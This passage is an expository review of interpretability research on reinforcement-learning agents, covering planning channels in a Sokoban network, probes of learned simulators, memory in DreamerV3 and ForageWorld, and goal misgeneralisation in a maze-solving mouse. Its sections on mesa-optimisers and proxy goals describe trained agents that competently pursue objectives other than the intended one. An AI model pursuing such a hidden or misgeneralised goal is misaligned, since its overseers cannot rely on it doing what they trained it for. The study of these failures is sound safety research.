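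Now the box's square has two active directions, and the agent can push only one way. The short-term channels for different directions inhibit each other, which turns a small lead into a large one. Suppose "down" is at 0.52 and "right" at 0.50, and each update adds half the gap to the stronger and subtracts half from the weaker. The gap doubles every time, so after five updates the activations are 0.83 and 0.19. Taufeeque and colleagues call this the *winner-takes-all* mechanism. In their level, "down" won by the end of the second step, helped by slightly larger weights that break ties in its favour. When they set the kernels between the two directions to zero, both routes stayed active.

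Finally, the network turns its plan for the box into a plan for the agent. The agent has to stand above a box to push it down, so the "agent down" channel copies the "box down" channel, shifted up by one square. Agent-movement channels also extend a path from the agent to that position. Four of the next-action channels pick out the move on the agent's current square, and four more spread it across the board for the last layers to read. After each move, the new observation cancels the part of the plan the agent has just carried out.

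### Dead ends and negative activations

A search must also be able to abandon a bad route. In this network, walls produce negative activations, which the plan extension kernels spread along a path just as they spread positive ones.

In one 20 × 20 level, a path growing backwards from the target reached a square where it could go straight or turn. The kernels for straight lines are stronger, so it went straight, then turned at a wall and ran into another wall. Negative activation spread back along the path and weakened it as far as the junction. The other branch then grew and reached the box. When the researchers forced the activations at that last wall to be positive, the plan continued through the wall.

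The researchers repeated this test on cases from 512 levels in which part of a plan had suddenly faded next to a square with negative activation. Making that square's activation positive prevented the fading in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels, but only 48.9% for short-term ones. They attribute the lower rate to negative activations in the short-term channels serving other purposes too, such as choosing between directions.

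**The plan extension kernels are part of a world model.** They encode where a box ends up after a push in each direction, and walls cancel pushes that the game wouldn't allow. We can see these kernels helping to produce the agent's choices, while proofs about implicit world models establish only that someone could infer such information from a capable agent's choices. Because the kernels are in the network's weights, a probe on its activations can find the plan they produced but not the kernels themselves.

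The network represents each box's route separately instead of representing whole future positions of the board, and the kernels described here don't explain how it detects that one box would block another's way. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, the version of the study published at the ICLR conference in 2026, therefore describes the kernels as part of a learned transition model.

### How well the account holds up

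If the path channels hold the plan, erasing their memory should hurt performance far more than erasing the memory of other channels. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the activations in a group of channels with ones computed from the previous observation alone, so the channels still worked but lost anything built up over earlier steps. This cut the solve rate on medium-difficulty levels by 57.6% when done to the 59 path channels and by 10.5% when done to the 37 others. Because the groups differ in size, the researchers also tested 37 randomly chosen path channels, and the solve rate fell by 41.3%.

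The account also led to a successful repair. The network often fails on boards much larger than those it trained on, apparently because the activations in its path channels fade as a path grows, which stops the path from extending beyond 10 to 15 squares. Multiplying the kernels that maintain the plan by 1.2 let paths grow further. The network then solved a zigzag level at sizes up to 25 × 25, compared with 15 × 15 before, and the level with the dead end at 40 × 40. With a factor of 1.4, the plan on that 40 × 40 board got stuck in a loop.

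Four more networks of the same design, trained from different random starting weights, developed similar mechanisms. An automatic method found between 28 and 36 plan-related channels in each of them, along with the plan extension kernels. Most of the five networks, counting the original, clearly showed the winner-takes-all pattern. In the original, that pattern was in place after 19 million steps, less than 1% of training.

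The explanation is incomplete. The 21 unlabelled channels are sometimes important, especially in harder levels. Nobody has explained how the network switches between boxes partway through a plan, or why moving the agent by one square can change which route it chooses. The kernels are also less regular than described. The neat pattern appears when the researchers average many kernels, but most individual "box down" kernels don't match it. All five networks also share a design whose grids of activations line up with the board, which probably makes their plans easier to read than those of most agents.

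### Why the probes were less precise than the channels

Taufeeque and colleagues compared their channel labels with probes that the 2024 study had trained on the same network. They took 10,000 moments of play and tried to make the agent choose a different action by changing its activations. Changing the box-movement channels worked in 86.3% of cases, and using the probe for box movement worked in 82.5%. For agent movement, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. (These are low partly because the agent's own path has no influence while it is pushing a box, and the researchers didn't exclude those moments.)

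Their explanation is that **the probes put weight both on channels that carry the plan and on channels that merely correlate with it**. Suppose one channel drives the agent's moves and another copies it without affecting anything. Both predict the moves equally well, so a probe penalized for large weights will split its weight evenly between them. An intervention of size 1 along the probe's direction then changes each channel by 0.71, whereas a direct edit of the same size would change the channel that drives the moves by 1.

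The paper concludes that what the probes found is predictive but not causal, which is too strong. A success rate of 82.5% requires some causal influence, and the 3.8-point difference for box movement is within the margins of error. The result for agent movement is much better evidence for the paper's conclusion. Bush and colleagues' 98.8% doesn't contradict that result, because they intervened on a whole route, step after step, in levels with two clear alternatives.

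*Where's the Plan?* (2026) found a similar gap in language models. Even when probes could decode a plan well, patching activations did not necessarily change what the model wrote.

### A preference for short paths that no activation stores

Taufeeque and colleagues found that the network's path activations don't encode the length of a route at all. If the activations were estimates of future reward, they should be weaker on longer routes, because the network received a penalty of 0.1 for each step in training. A route with 13 pushes should therefore be worth at least 0.6 less than one with 7.

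Yet the agent usually takes the shorter route, because plans grow at a limited speed and a short path normally connects the box to its target before a long one does. The winner-takes-all mechanism then strengthens the short path and suppresses any others still growing, so the network can favor shorter routes without measuring their lengths.

If this explanation is right, a longer path should win when it has a head start. The researchers built a level with routes of 13 and 7 squares and set the network's starting activations so that both routes were almost complete. When each had two squares left to fill, both reached the target. The longer one arrived with the higher activation, because its last squares used the stronger kernels for straight lines, and it won. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter had two, the shorter one won. The test used a single handmade level and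 an artificial starting state, but it separated a path's length from the time the path takes to connect, which ordinary play almost never does.

The agent's preference about how far to push a box is in the *dynamics* of the computation, meaning how the activations change from tick to tick. A researcher who looked only for a stored number would have missed it. A probe for path length could fail on every path channel, which would suggest that the agent has no such preference.

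The preference for short routes may also have little to do with the size of the step penalty. Bush and colleagues' network lost only 0.01 reward per step, and it too took the short route without intervention. That would make sense if the preference comes mainly from how plans spread across the board. The comparison is only suggestive, since discounting also rewards finishing sooner.

In some episodes, Bush and colleagues also removed a wall partway through, which opened a shorter route for a box. The plan switched to the new route in three of the five examples they show and kept the old one in the other two. They suspected that the network treats some routes as complete and stops searching. The winner-takes-all mechanism would have this effect, because a completed route suppresses any new one. An agent that kept to the old route would take extra steps, which its training reward discouraged.

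### Whether the path activations are a value function

Taufeeque and colleagues argue that path activations work like Q-values because they determine which direction the agent pushes a box from a given square. Targets supply positive activation and obstacles supply negative activation, and both spread along a path to the squares where the agent chooses a direction. This resembles how the Bellman equation passes values back from later states to earlier ones.

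But the evidence here suggests that path activations are more like action scores computed for every square of the board than like Q-values. A Q-value predicts future reward, and these activations leave out the penalty that the agent receives at every step. They also contain biases unrelated to reward, such as the larger weights for "down" that break ties. The activations do rank the options, but so do the action scores of any policy network, which aren't expected to predict future reward.

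Training copies of the network with different rewards for finishing a level could test the claim. Q-values would have to grow with the reward, but scores that only rank routes could stay the same. The researchers are cautious in places, writing in the paper that the activations "bear similarities" to a value function and describing what they found in the slides as ["sort of a value function"].

The network also has an ordinary critic. Taufeeque and colleagues think it probably estimates the remaining penalty by counting the active squares in the path channels, but they don't report testing this. If they are right, path length affects the critic's estimate but not the choice between routes. Reading the critic would then mislead us about how the policy chooses, as it did with CoinRun.

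### Whether the network is an optimiser

The paper also claims that the network is a *mesa-optimiser*, a term Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced in 2019 for a trained system that itself searches for ways to achieve some objective. The worry is that this objective may differ from the one its designers intended. Taufeeque and colleagues present their network as proof that mesa-optimisers exist. They regard the mismatch over path length as a harmless example of an inner objective that differs from the training reward.

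There is strong evidence that the network searches. It builds several partial routes, abandons those that hit walls, chooses among the rest, and performs better when given more time. In their slides, Taufeeque and colleagues define an optimiser as an algorithm that considers many plans and picks the best by some criterion, and the network roughly meets that definition.

The objective is harder to find. Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires an explicitly represented objective, but nobody has located a part of this network that scores complete plans. The criterion is spread across the kernels that start paths at boxes and targets, the signals from walls, and the competition between routes, so there is no single number someone could change to make the agent prefer long routes.

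Behaviour gives some idea of what the search is for. Bush and colleagues removed the agent from some levels and showed them to their network, so that no action could move a box or earn reward. The network still planned routes from boxes to targets, although in some levels it later lost them. "Connect boxes to targets" therefore describes the search better than "collect reward" does. The researchers could recognise that goal because Sokoban marks its targets on the board and they already knew the aim of the game.

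## What probes find in learned simulators and in agents with memory

Researchers had to search the Sokoban network for a world model because nobody had built one into it. Many other agents have a learned *simulator*, a separate network trained to predict what happens next. These agents are easier to inspect in some ways, mainly because researchers can run the simulator and look at its predictions. But its activations are unlabeled, as in any other network, and researchers still have to study the policy separately.

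### How IRIS and DIAMOND predict the next frame

IRIS and DIAMOND are agents that learn an Atari game from 100,000 actions, or about two hours of play. In each round of training, the agent plays the real game, the simulator trains on all the frames collected so far, and then the policy trains inside the simulator.

*Transformers are Sample-Efficient World Models* (Micheli, Alonso and Fleuret, 2022) builds the IRIS simulator from two networks. The first compresses each frame into a few *tokens*, which are entries from a fixed vocabulary, and can turn tokens back into an image. With 16 tokens and a vocabulary of 512, each frame is compressed to 144 bits, so small details can get lost. The second network is a transformer, the design behind most language models. It takes the tokens of recent frames and the agent's actions, and predicts the tokens of the next frame one at a time. It also predicts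 the reward and whether the episode ends.

DIAMOND (Alonso, Jelley and colleagues, 2024, *Diffusion for World Modeling*) predicts whole images with a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from pictures. To predict a frame, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in three passes, based on the recent frames and actions. A separate network predicts the reward and whether the episode ends. A single pass was enough for Breakout, but in Boxing it produced a blurred average of the opponent's possible moves. The agent's own boxer stayed sharp because the model receives the agent's action.

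Some of what a simulator has learned is visible without a probe. When Alonso and colleagues trained the IRIS and DIAMOND simulators on the same recordings, IRIS sometimes drew an enemy in the game Asterix as a reward and then as an enemy again. They also trained a larger version of DIAMOND's simulator on 87 hours of the shooting game Counter-Strike, and people could play inside it with a keyboard and mouse. It wrongly let them jump again in mid-air, because players in the recordings had rarely tried this and the network hadn't learned that the game ignores it. A mistake like that would be much harder to find in a model-free agent, which outputs only actions and values.

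Neither agent runs its simulator forward to choose a move in the real game, so each needs the simulator, like the critic, only during training.

### Decoding the ball, the paddle and the score

In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) probed both simulators on Breakout and Pong. The correct labels for 10,000 frames of each game came from the Atari console's memory. Zhang trained a linear probe and a small nonlinear network to predict each label from each layer's activations. The table shows the best layer's R² for Breakout. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no better than always guessing the average, and a negative value means worse.

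| Variable | IRIS, linear | IRIS, nonlinear | DIAMOND, linear | DIAMOND, nonlinear | Raw pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, horizontal | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.91 | −1.31 |
| Ball, vertical | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.63 | −0.48 |
| Paddle | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Score | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The perfect results for the paddle and the score are the least informative, because a probe can read both directly from the image. The ball result is more informative, but its baseline may be unfairly weak. If the pixel probe used every colour value in a 64 × 64 image, it had to fit 12,288 weights with only 8,000 training frames, so it could easily have fitted noise. A weighted sum of pixels should be able to locate a bright ball on a dark background fairly easily, much as four weights were enough to give the distance to G in the corridor. Some of the gap between −1.31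 and 0.85 probably comes from the baseline having too little data.

Zhang concludes that the representations are approximately linear, since nonlinear probes did only slightly better. This holds for IRIS, but in DIAMOND it depends on the layer. At the narrowest point of the network, the nonlinear probe improved on the linear one by only 0.04. In one later layer, the linear probe scored −0.27 for the ball's horizontal position and the nonlinear one 0.91. A researcher using only linear probes there would have thought the ball's position was missing. In Pong, which has no bricks to complicate the task, linear probes reached 0.97 for IRIS and 0.98 for DIAMOND.

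In IRIS, probes on the network that turns frames into tokens recovered the ball's horizontal position in Breakout with an R² of 0.83. Probes on the transformer, which does the predicting, reached only 0.85. The probes didn't test whether the activations encode where the ball will go next. Zhang acknowledges that probes trained on single frames may miss this.

Zhang also pushed the activations in one of IRIS's middle layers along each probe's direction and measured how much the predicted token probabilities changed. Stronger pushes produced bigger changes, with correlations of at least 0.96. This is weak evidence that the simulator uses these representations, though Zhang takes it as confirmation. A harder push in almost any direction should change the output more, and the study reports no random pushes for comparison. In Sokoban, pushes in random directions often changed the agent's route.

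The measure also doesn't distinguish between kinds of change. If a direction means "ball further right", pushing along it should move the ball right in the predicted next frame, but a garbled scoreboard could produce an equally large change. Even a push of size 40 for the ball changed the predictions only about as much as going from 50–50 to 53–47 on a two-way choice. The same push for the paddle was more like going from 50–50 to 63–37.

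Replacing single tokens had much larger effects. The most important token covered part of the score display and the bricks, and replacing it changed about half of the predicted tokens. This is expected of a network that has to predict the whole screen, and it doesn't show whether the policy uses the score.

### When a good agent has a poor simulator

Micheli and colleagues showed that after 120 games of Pong, IRIS could exactly reproduce a recorded rally from its first two frames and the players' real actions. In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) set a harder test for five other simulators, including DIAMOND's. They trained each agent as usual, froze its simulator, and trained a new policy from scratch inside it. They then ran the agent's original policy and the new one in the real game, where results range from −21 to 21.

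| Agent | Original policy | New policy from the frozen simulator |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

Lu and colleagues trained only one copy of each agent, but the drops are large. They repeated the test on a standard set of 26 Atari games for every agent except DIAMOND, and each agent's new policy did worse in at least 22 games.

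An unrelated PPO policy also played inside the frozen Pong simulators. Balls vanished or reversed direction for no reason, and in DIAMOND the player's own paddle disappeared. The agents' original policies had produced games that looked consistent in the same simulators. A person who watched only those games would have greatly overestimated how much the simulators had learned.

Together with Zhang's results, this suggests that a simulator can represent the ball's position almost perfectly and still be unreliable at predicting what happens to the ball. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different copies of DIAMOND. Lu and colleagues think that, for training, a simulator only has to be accurate in situations close to those the current policy produces, and that new frames from the real game keep correcting it. They tested this by freezing simulators partway through training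 while the policy went on learning. DreamerV3 and DIAMOND got worse, as expected, but Simulus didn't, so this can't be the full explanation.

Another problem is that the ball covers very few pixels, so errors in drawing it barely affect the average error that training reduces. Lu and colleagues trained new simulators with an extra penalty for mistakes on the ball. Policies trained on images from these simulators scored 5.8 to 12.0 points higher for four of the five designs, though the best still averaged −1.0.

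### Memory circuits in DreamerV3

In DreamerV3, the policy acts on the simulator's internal state instead of an image. The simulator updates this state at every step, so the state also serves as the agent's memory. The agent needs it during play as well as in training.

In *Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3*, Sobotka (2025) looked for the parts of the network that handle memory, using a *differentiable* extraction method, one that gradient descent can optimise. Such methods usually give each weight a score between 0 and 1 and train the scores to preserve performance, with a penalty for each weight kept. They then round the scores to get a *mask*, which keeps some weights and sets the others to zero. Sobotka found subnetworks that kept full performance with as little as 0.16% of the original parameters.

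According to Sobotka, these subnetworks store memories and act on them. But a mask identifies weights without showing what they store. In a network with 10 million parameters, 0.16% would still be 16,000 weights to interpret.

The masks also improved the play of undertrained agents, which shows that choosing which weights to keep can add skill. A subnetwork that performs well on its own may therefore not be what the full network relies on. Sobotka's editing experiments are more direct evidence, because they used the subnetworks to change the agent's behaviour after training and succeeded 90% of the time on average.

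### A foraging agent without a simulator

Agents can have memory without a simulator. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025) studies model-free agents in ForageWorld, a survival game its authors adapted from Craftax. The agent starts in the middle of a new 96 × 96 arena and sees only the 9 × 11 squares around it. It has to find cows and lakes, avoid predators, and sleep. Cows run out where the agent eats them, so it has to leave each patch of food and come back later.

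The reward at each step depends on whether the agent's health, food, water and energy are above 5, about half their maximum:

reward = 0.1 × (1 + the sum of four signs)

Each sign is 1 if the level is above 5, −1 if it is below, and 0 if it is exactly 5. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe the reward as positive only when all four levels are above 5, but their formula also gives a positive reward when one or two are below. The reward is 0.5 with all four above, 0.3 with one below, and 0.1 with two below.

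The agents, trained with PPO, had a recurrent layer of 512 units that carried information from step to step. They began each episode by exploring in widening loops, like the search paths of desert ants, and later returned to food patches by direct routes. Agents without the recurrent layer got stuck in small loops and died sooner.

Neuroscientists often try to decode an animal's location from its neurons, and Simmons-Edler and colleagues did the same with the agent's recurrent layer. They trained linear decoders on the first 75% of each episode to predict the distance and direction between the agent's current position and its position a given number of steps earlier or later. On the rest of each episode, the decoders beat chance up to 50 to 100 steps into the past and the future.

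**The researchers trained the network directly to represent its position.** Besides learning from reward, it had to output its location relative to the starting point, and it was corrected with the true location. When the researchers removed this extra task, decoding accuracy for position fell to chance. The agents still moved in much the same way, though they performed worse in large arenas. Either much of their foraging doesn't depend on representing position, or they represented it in a form that linear decoders can't recover.

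Decoding the future is also less impressive than it sounds, because a decoder that knew only the agent's current position could beat the chance baseline, which was just an average displacement. For example, an agent near the eastern edge of the arena can't go much further east, so in 100 steps it will probably be further west. A better baseline would be a decoder that receives only the true current position.

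Simmons-Edler and colleagues call the behaviour "planning-like" and treat the furthest future position they can decode as the agent's planning horizon. This is a much looser standard than Bush and colleagues' definition of planning, which requires the agent to evaluate possible actions. An agent that always walked in the same widening loops would have predictable future positions without considering alternatives. Nobody changed the decoded information in ForageWorld to see whether the agent would take a different route.

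The researchers borrowed another method from studies of animal behaviour. They used a regression on 7,978 occasions when one of five agents returned to a food patch to find which features of a patch predicted the choice. The strongest predictors were a recent visit and a large number of cows. The agents also tended to avoid patches where they had met predators, but this effect was much weaker.

This result comes closer than any other in this section to measuring what an agent pursues, and it is based on behaviour rather than activations. The reward has no term for predators, so the agents probably avoid them to protect their health. The regression can't confirm this, because an agent that avoided predators as a goal in itself would make similar choices.

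The study included only PPO agents, so it doesn't show whether a learned simulator would have improved their foraging or made them easier to interpret. *World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) argues that a learned simulator is particularly useful for deciding when to leave a patch, because the agent has to anticipate when the food will run out.

### Why an accurate simulator doesn't reveal the agent's goals

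A simulator predicts what an action will lead to, regardless of why the action is taken. If someone froze DIAMOND's Pong simulator, reversed the sign of the predicted reward, and trained a new policy inside it, the policy would learn to miss the ball. A probe would still find the ball's position in the same simulator activations. Conversely, under value equivalence, agents with different world models can have the same values.

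A separate simulator usually outputs predicted reward, one labelled quantity that a policy network lacks. Researchers can edit a frame and see whether the prediction rises, as Michaud and colleagues did with learned reward functions. But this only shows what the simulator has learned about the training reward. The console's memory and the recordings of later play supplied labels for the ball, the score and the agent's path, but neither contains a label for the policy's goal.

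In *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets* (Nijjer, 2026), DreamerV3-style agents learned four gridworld tasks in a row, such as opening a locked door and getting past lava, and kept all their earlier experience to train on. By the end, the policy could no longer do some of the old tasks, but the simulator could still distinguish rewarding situations in those tasks about as well as before, and the value estimates had survived too. Someone who inspected only the simulator and the value estimates would have expected the agent to still succeed at tasks it now failed.

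Nijjer then froze the simulator and tried to restore a lost skill using only imagined play, with no steps in the real environment. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed in all three runs, but training the policy to imitate the best imagined episodes succeeded in all three, so the simulator still held enough information to do the task. Nijjer had to rank episodes that reached a reward above those that were only predicted to reach one, because with faulty rankings the agent learned to imitate walking into lava.

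## Searching for goals inside a trained policy

A simulator or a critic can be accurate while the policy pursues something else, so a search for an agent's goals has to examine the policy itself. The best-studied case is a simulated mouse in a maze, trained by Langosco and colleagues, who also trained the CoinRun agent. The mouse earned a reward of 10 for reaching the cheese, which during training was always somewhere in the 5 × 5 block of squares at the top right of the maze. In new mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the mouse often runs past the turning that leads to the cheese and heads for the top-right corner.

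Like the CoinRun agent, the mouse still navigates competently in levels it has never seen, but it goes to the wrong place. This is called *goal misgeneralisation*, and it differs from an ordinary failure, in which an agent in an unfamiliar maze bumps into walls.

### How training lets a wrong goal through

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* gives a formal account of how this can happen. The true goal is to reach the cheese, and the *proxy goal* is to reach the corner. A training maze fails to distinguish the two if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal, as when the cheese is in the corner. Suppose only one training maze in 1,000 distinguishes them, and the best possible score in any maze is 1. A mouse that always goes to the corner then loses at most 0.001 on average. Training never reaches the exact optimum, so if it stops within 0.001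 of the best average score, the result may well be a mouse that always goes to the corner.

The proposed remedy is to train for the worst case instead of the average. An adversary chooses the mazes in which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score, so a mouse that ignores the cheese will keep getting mazes with the cheese far from the corner. The paper proves that if a policy's worst-case shortfall is within 0.001 of the smallest achievable, the policy falls at most 0.001 short in any mixture of the available mazes. The method needs a reward that is correct even in the rare mazes and an adversary that can find them. In the paper's experiments, existing methods of this kind made goal misgeneralisation less common but didn't always prevent it.

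None of this predicts which goal a particular agent will learn. For that, researchers have to examine the agent.

### What predicts the mouse's choice

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied the mouse's network. Its 3.5 million weights are too many for anyone to read a goal such as "go to the corner" directly from them, as one sometimes can from a decision tree, so they started with the mouse's behaviour. Because the mazes have no loops, the routes to the cheese and to the corner often start out the same and then split at a *decision square*. They ran the mouse in 10,000 mazes and kept the 5,239 that had a decision square and had the cheese outside the training region.

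The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these, so someone who always predicted "cheese" would be right 71.4% of the time. A simple regression was right 82.4% of the time, using three features of the maze:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner;
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese;
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese.

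Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals, depending on the context. Because of reward ambiguity, these choices could also come from a single goal that trades the cheese off against the corner. But the straight-line distance still predicted the choice after the researchers accounted for the number of steps, which counts against a sensible trade-off because a mouse can't walk through walls. Apparently cheese attracts the mouse partly because it looks close.

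The training set-up may explain why the mouse learned both tendencies. The cheese's position varied within its 5 × 5 block, so a mouse that only knew the way to the corner would sometimes have missed it. Heading for the top right got the mouse most of the way, and noticing the cheese helped with the last few steps.

### Channels that track the cheese

A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations. Mini and colleagues looked at these grids for mazes that differed only in where the cheese was, and found 11 channels with high activations at the cheese's location.

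To test whether the network uses this information, they replaced the activations in the 11 channels with activations from a different maze. If the channels matter because they carry the cheese's location, the replacement should affect the mouse only when the cheese is in a different place in the other maze. Across 200 mazes, the most likely action at the decision square changed in 40% of cases when the cheese's location differed and in 11% when it was the same. The changes when the location was the same suggest that these channels also carry some other information about the maze.

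The 40% is better compared with how often the action changes when someone actually moves the cheese than with 100%. Moving the cheese won't always change the action, because the mouse often ignores it and two different locations can call for the same first step.

In one experiment, the researchers changed a single activation out of 32,768, setting it to 5.5 in one of the cheese-tracking channels. The mouse often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. The edit worked less well the further the target was from the route to the top-right corner, and the mouse sometimes ignored the edit, just as it sometimes ignores real cheese.

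To measure this, Mini and colleagues took the direct path to each square and calculated a kind of average (the geometric mean) of the probabilities that the mouse would take each step. In mazes of 13 × 13 squares with the cheese removed, this came to 0.647 with the single edit and 0.695 with a smaller edit to all 11 channels. The difference is larger than it looks, because errors build up along a path. At 0.647 per step, the mouse would complete a ten-step path without a wrong move 1.3% of the time, and at 0.695 it would do so 2.6% of the time. (It can still arrive after a detour.)

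### Why real cheese worked better than any edit

Putting real cheese on a square attracted the mouse more strongly than any of the edits did. Mini and colleagues attribute this to other cheese-tracking mechanisms in the network that they didn't find. Real cheese changes the image, so it affects every part of the network that responds to cheese, while an edit to 11 channels leaves the rest of the network processing a maze without cheese.

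The edits were also crude. They used one large number, whereas real cheese presumably produces a pattern of high and low activations in each channel. Each activation also covers more than one square of the full 25 × 25 game grid, so an edit can only target a rough area.

The 11 channels contain the cheese's location, which is a fact about the maze. Moving the high activation redirects the mouse by changing where the cheese seems to be, but it doesn't change how strongly cheese attracts the mouse compared with the corner.

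Another of Mini and colleagues' experiments came closer to that. They subtracted the network's activations for a maze without cheese from its activations for the same maze with cheese, and called the difference the "cheese vector". Subtracting this vector during play made the mouse much less likely to turn towards the cheese. Adding it did nothing, though it should have had the opposite effect if the vector controlled how strongly the mouse is drawn to cheese. Subtracting it seems to work mainly by keeping information about the cheese from reaching the rest of the network. A similar vector for the top-right corner also worked in only one direction. Adding it made the mouse more likely to go to the corner, but subtracting it had no effect.

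The researchers found where the network represents one possible target, and could partly control the mouse by changing that representation. They didn't find what determines whether the mouse goes to the cheese or the corner.

### Predicting goals from an agent's training

The mouse is one network with one training history. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents in many different ways and looked for rules that predict what each agent will pursue.

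Brown and Young's agents also move through mazes, but the goal is an object with a particular shape and colour, such as a red cross. They trained twelve agents on one object each, then trained copies of these further, each on one of eight red or black objects, which gave 96 more agents. They placed each agent in mazes containing two objects and counted how often it reached each one first over 100 episodes. The 24 objects they used made 276 pairs and included a colour and two shapes that no agent had been trained to pursue.

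The agents could have behaved erratically in these mazes, since training had never rewarded a choice between objects. To check, Brown and Young tried to summarise each agent's choices with one score per object, with the difference between two scores determining the odds of choosing one object over the other. This works only if the choices are consistent. For example, an agent that picks A over B three times out of four, and B over C three times out of four, should pick A over C nine times out of ten, because the odds multiply (3 × 3 = 9 to 1). Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in 89.7% of the remaining pairs.

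What an agent ended up pursuing depended on several things:

- **Shape counted for more than colour.** Crosses had the strongest influence and black had the weakest. (The walls of the mazes are also black, which may be why.)
- **Early goals persisted.** Agents still favoured features of their first goal after a second stage of training that didn't involve them.
- **Familiar features crowded out new ones.** If the second goal shared a feature with the first, the agent came to favour that feature more strongly and learned less about the new one.

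Brown and Young explain all this with a simple model, which they call *latent policy gradients*. Each feature has a score, and an object's score is the sum of its features' scores. Training on an object raises its score to a fixed target, and features that the network picks up easily get a larger share of the increase. In the fitted model the target is about 1.43, and the learning rates are roughly 8.9 for crosses, 4.8 for blue and 4.5 for red. Suppose all scores start at zero, and ignore the smaller effects that features have on each other. Then the model gives:

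| Training | Cross | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue cross | 0.93 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Blue cross, then red cross | 1.26 | 0.51 | 0.17 |
| Red cross only | 0.95 | 0 | 0.48 |

After the first stage, a red cross has a score of 0.93 because of its shape. The second stage only has to add 0.5, and most of that goes to the cross again, so red ends up with 0.17 instead of 0.48. Blue keeps its 0.51 because nothing in the second stage lowers it. This agent would choose a blue ring over a red ring slightly more often than not, although it learned to pursue red last. Psychologists have found a similar effect in animal conditioning. An animal that has learned to expect food after a tone learns little about a light that later accompanies the tone.

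The full model has 57 fitted parameters, shared by all 298 agents in an enlarged version of the study that added distracting objects during training. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it still predicted the choices of agents with two. A version that used only the latest goal did worse than the full model. A version that left out the order of the stages did almost as well as the full model, so most of the variation seems to depend on which goals an agent has had rather than their order.

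Each training history had only one random seed, and all the agents used the same kind of convolutional network, a design that earlier research had found to favour shape over colour. With another design, the ranking of features could be quite different. Brown and Young also didn't look at activations, so they couldn't tell where in the network these preferences are.

### Simple policies first, better ones later

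Training can settle on one goal even when a better policy exists. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to how complex each policy is for a network to implement.

Imagine every possible setting of the network's weights as a point on a map. The height at each point is the *regret*, the gap between the best possible average return and the return that those weights achieve. A good policy is at the bottom of a valley. In a wide valley, many nearby settings do almost as well, while in a narrow one the weights have to be just right. The *local learning coefficient*, written λ, measures this narrowness. If V(ε) is the volume of nearby weight settings with regret within ε of the bottom, then for small ε, leaving out a slower-changing factor,

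V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

For example, suppose a network has one weight w and its regret is w². Regret is below ε when w is between −√ε and √ε, a range whose width is proportional to ε^½, so λ is ½. Adding a weight that has no effect on regret leaves λ at ½, while adding one that affects regret as much as the first raises it to 1. The coefficient therefore measures how many directions of change in the weights affect regret, with flatter directions counting for less. To estimate it for a real network, researchers sample settings close to the trained weights and measure how much worse those settings perform on average.

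Elliott and colleagues prove that for an idealised learner, which assigns probabilities to all weight settings and updates them after each episode, the preferred region is the one with the lowest value of

n × regret + λ × log n

where n is the number of episodes. The first term grows faster than the second, so a better policy wins eventually, but a simpler one can win for a long time. Take a policy with a λ of 126 and a better one with a λ of 329, and suppose their regrets differ by 0.2. The learner prefers the simpler policy until n / log n reaches (329 − 126) / 0.2, or about 1,015, which happens after roughly 9,300 episodes. If training ends before that, the learner favours the worse policy even though nothing has gone wrong with the optimisation.

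Those two coefficients come from the paper's experiments with another mouse, on an open 11 × 11 grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and in a random place in the others. Training had long plateaus separated by sudden changes. The table gives averages over 25 runs.

| Stage | What the mouse does | λ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left at random, whatever it sees | 28 |
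| 2 | Goes to the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 |
| 3 | Goes straight to the cheese | 329 |

At each change of stage, regret fell sharply and λ rose sharply, as the theory predicts. A developer who stopped training during the second stage would have a competent mouse with the wrong goal. Elliott and colleagues suggest that goal misgeneralisation in general may arise this way, when an agent learns a simpler policy instead of the intended one.

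The theorem applies to the idealised learner, however, while real networks train by gradient descent. Elliott and colleagues say the exact relationship between the two is still an open problem. The proof also requires a condition that holds in deterministic environments like this one but not in many others.

### Structure that changes while behaviour stays the same

In every run, λ gradually fell during the third stage, while the mouse's behaviour hardly changed. The network apparently came to implement the same policy in simpler ways.

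The follow-up paper, *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026), looks at these hidden changes in more detail. The term *susceptibility* comes from physics, where it can mean how much a magnetic field changes a material's magnetisation (Wang and Murfet, 2026, *Patterning*). Here, it is approximately the rate at which the complexity of a chosen layer would change if one starting position of the mouse and cheese became slightly more common in the training data. Researchers can calculate it without retraining the network, using the same samples of nearby weights that they use to estimate λ.

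During the first stage, the mouse ignores what it sees. Yet the susceptibilities already differ between positions where moving up and left can reach the cheese and positions where it can't. Elliott and colleagues describe this as a latent understanding of the environment, which seems too strong. If the mouse has almost no chance of reward from some position, small changes to its weights barely affect its regret there, so the susceptibility will be close to zero whatever the network represents.

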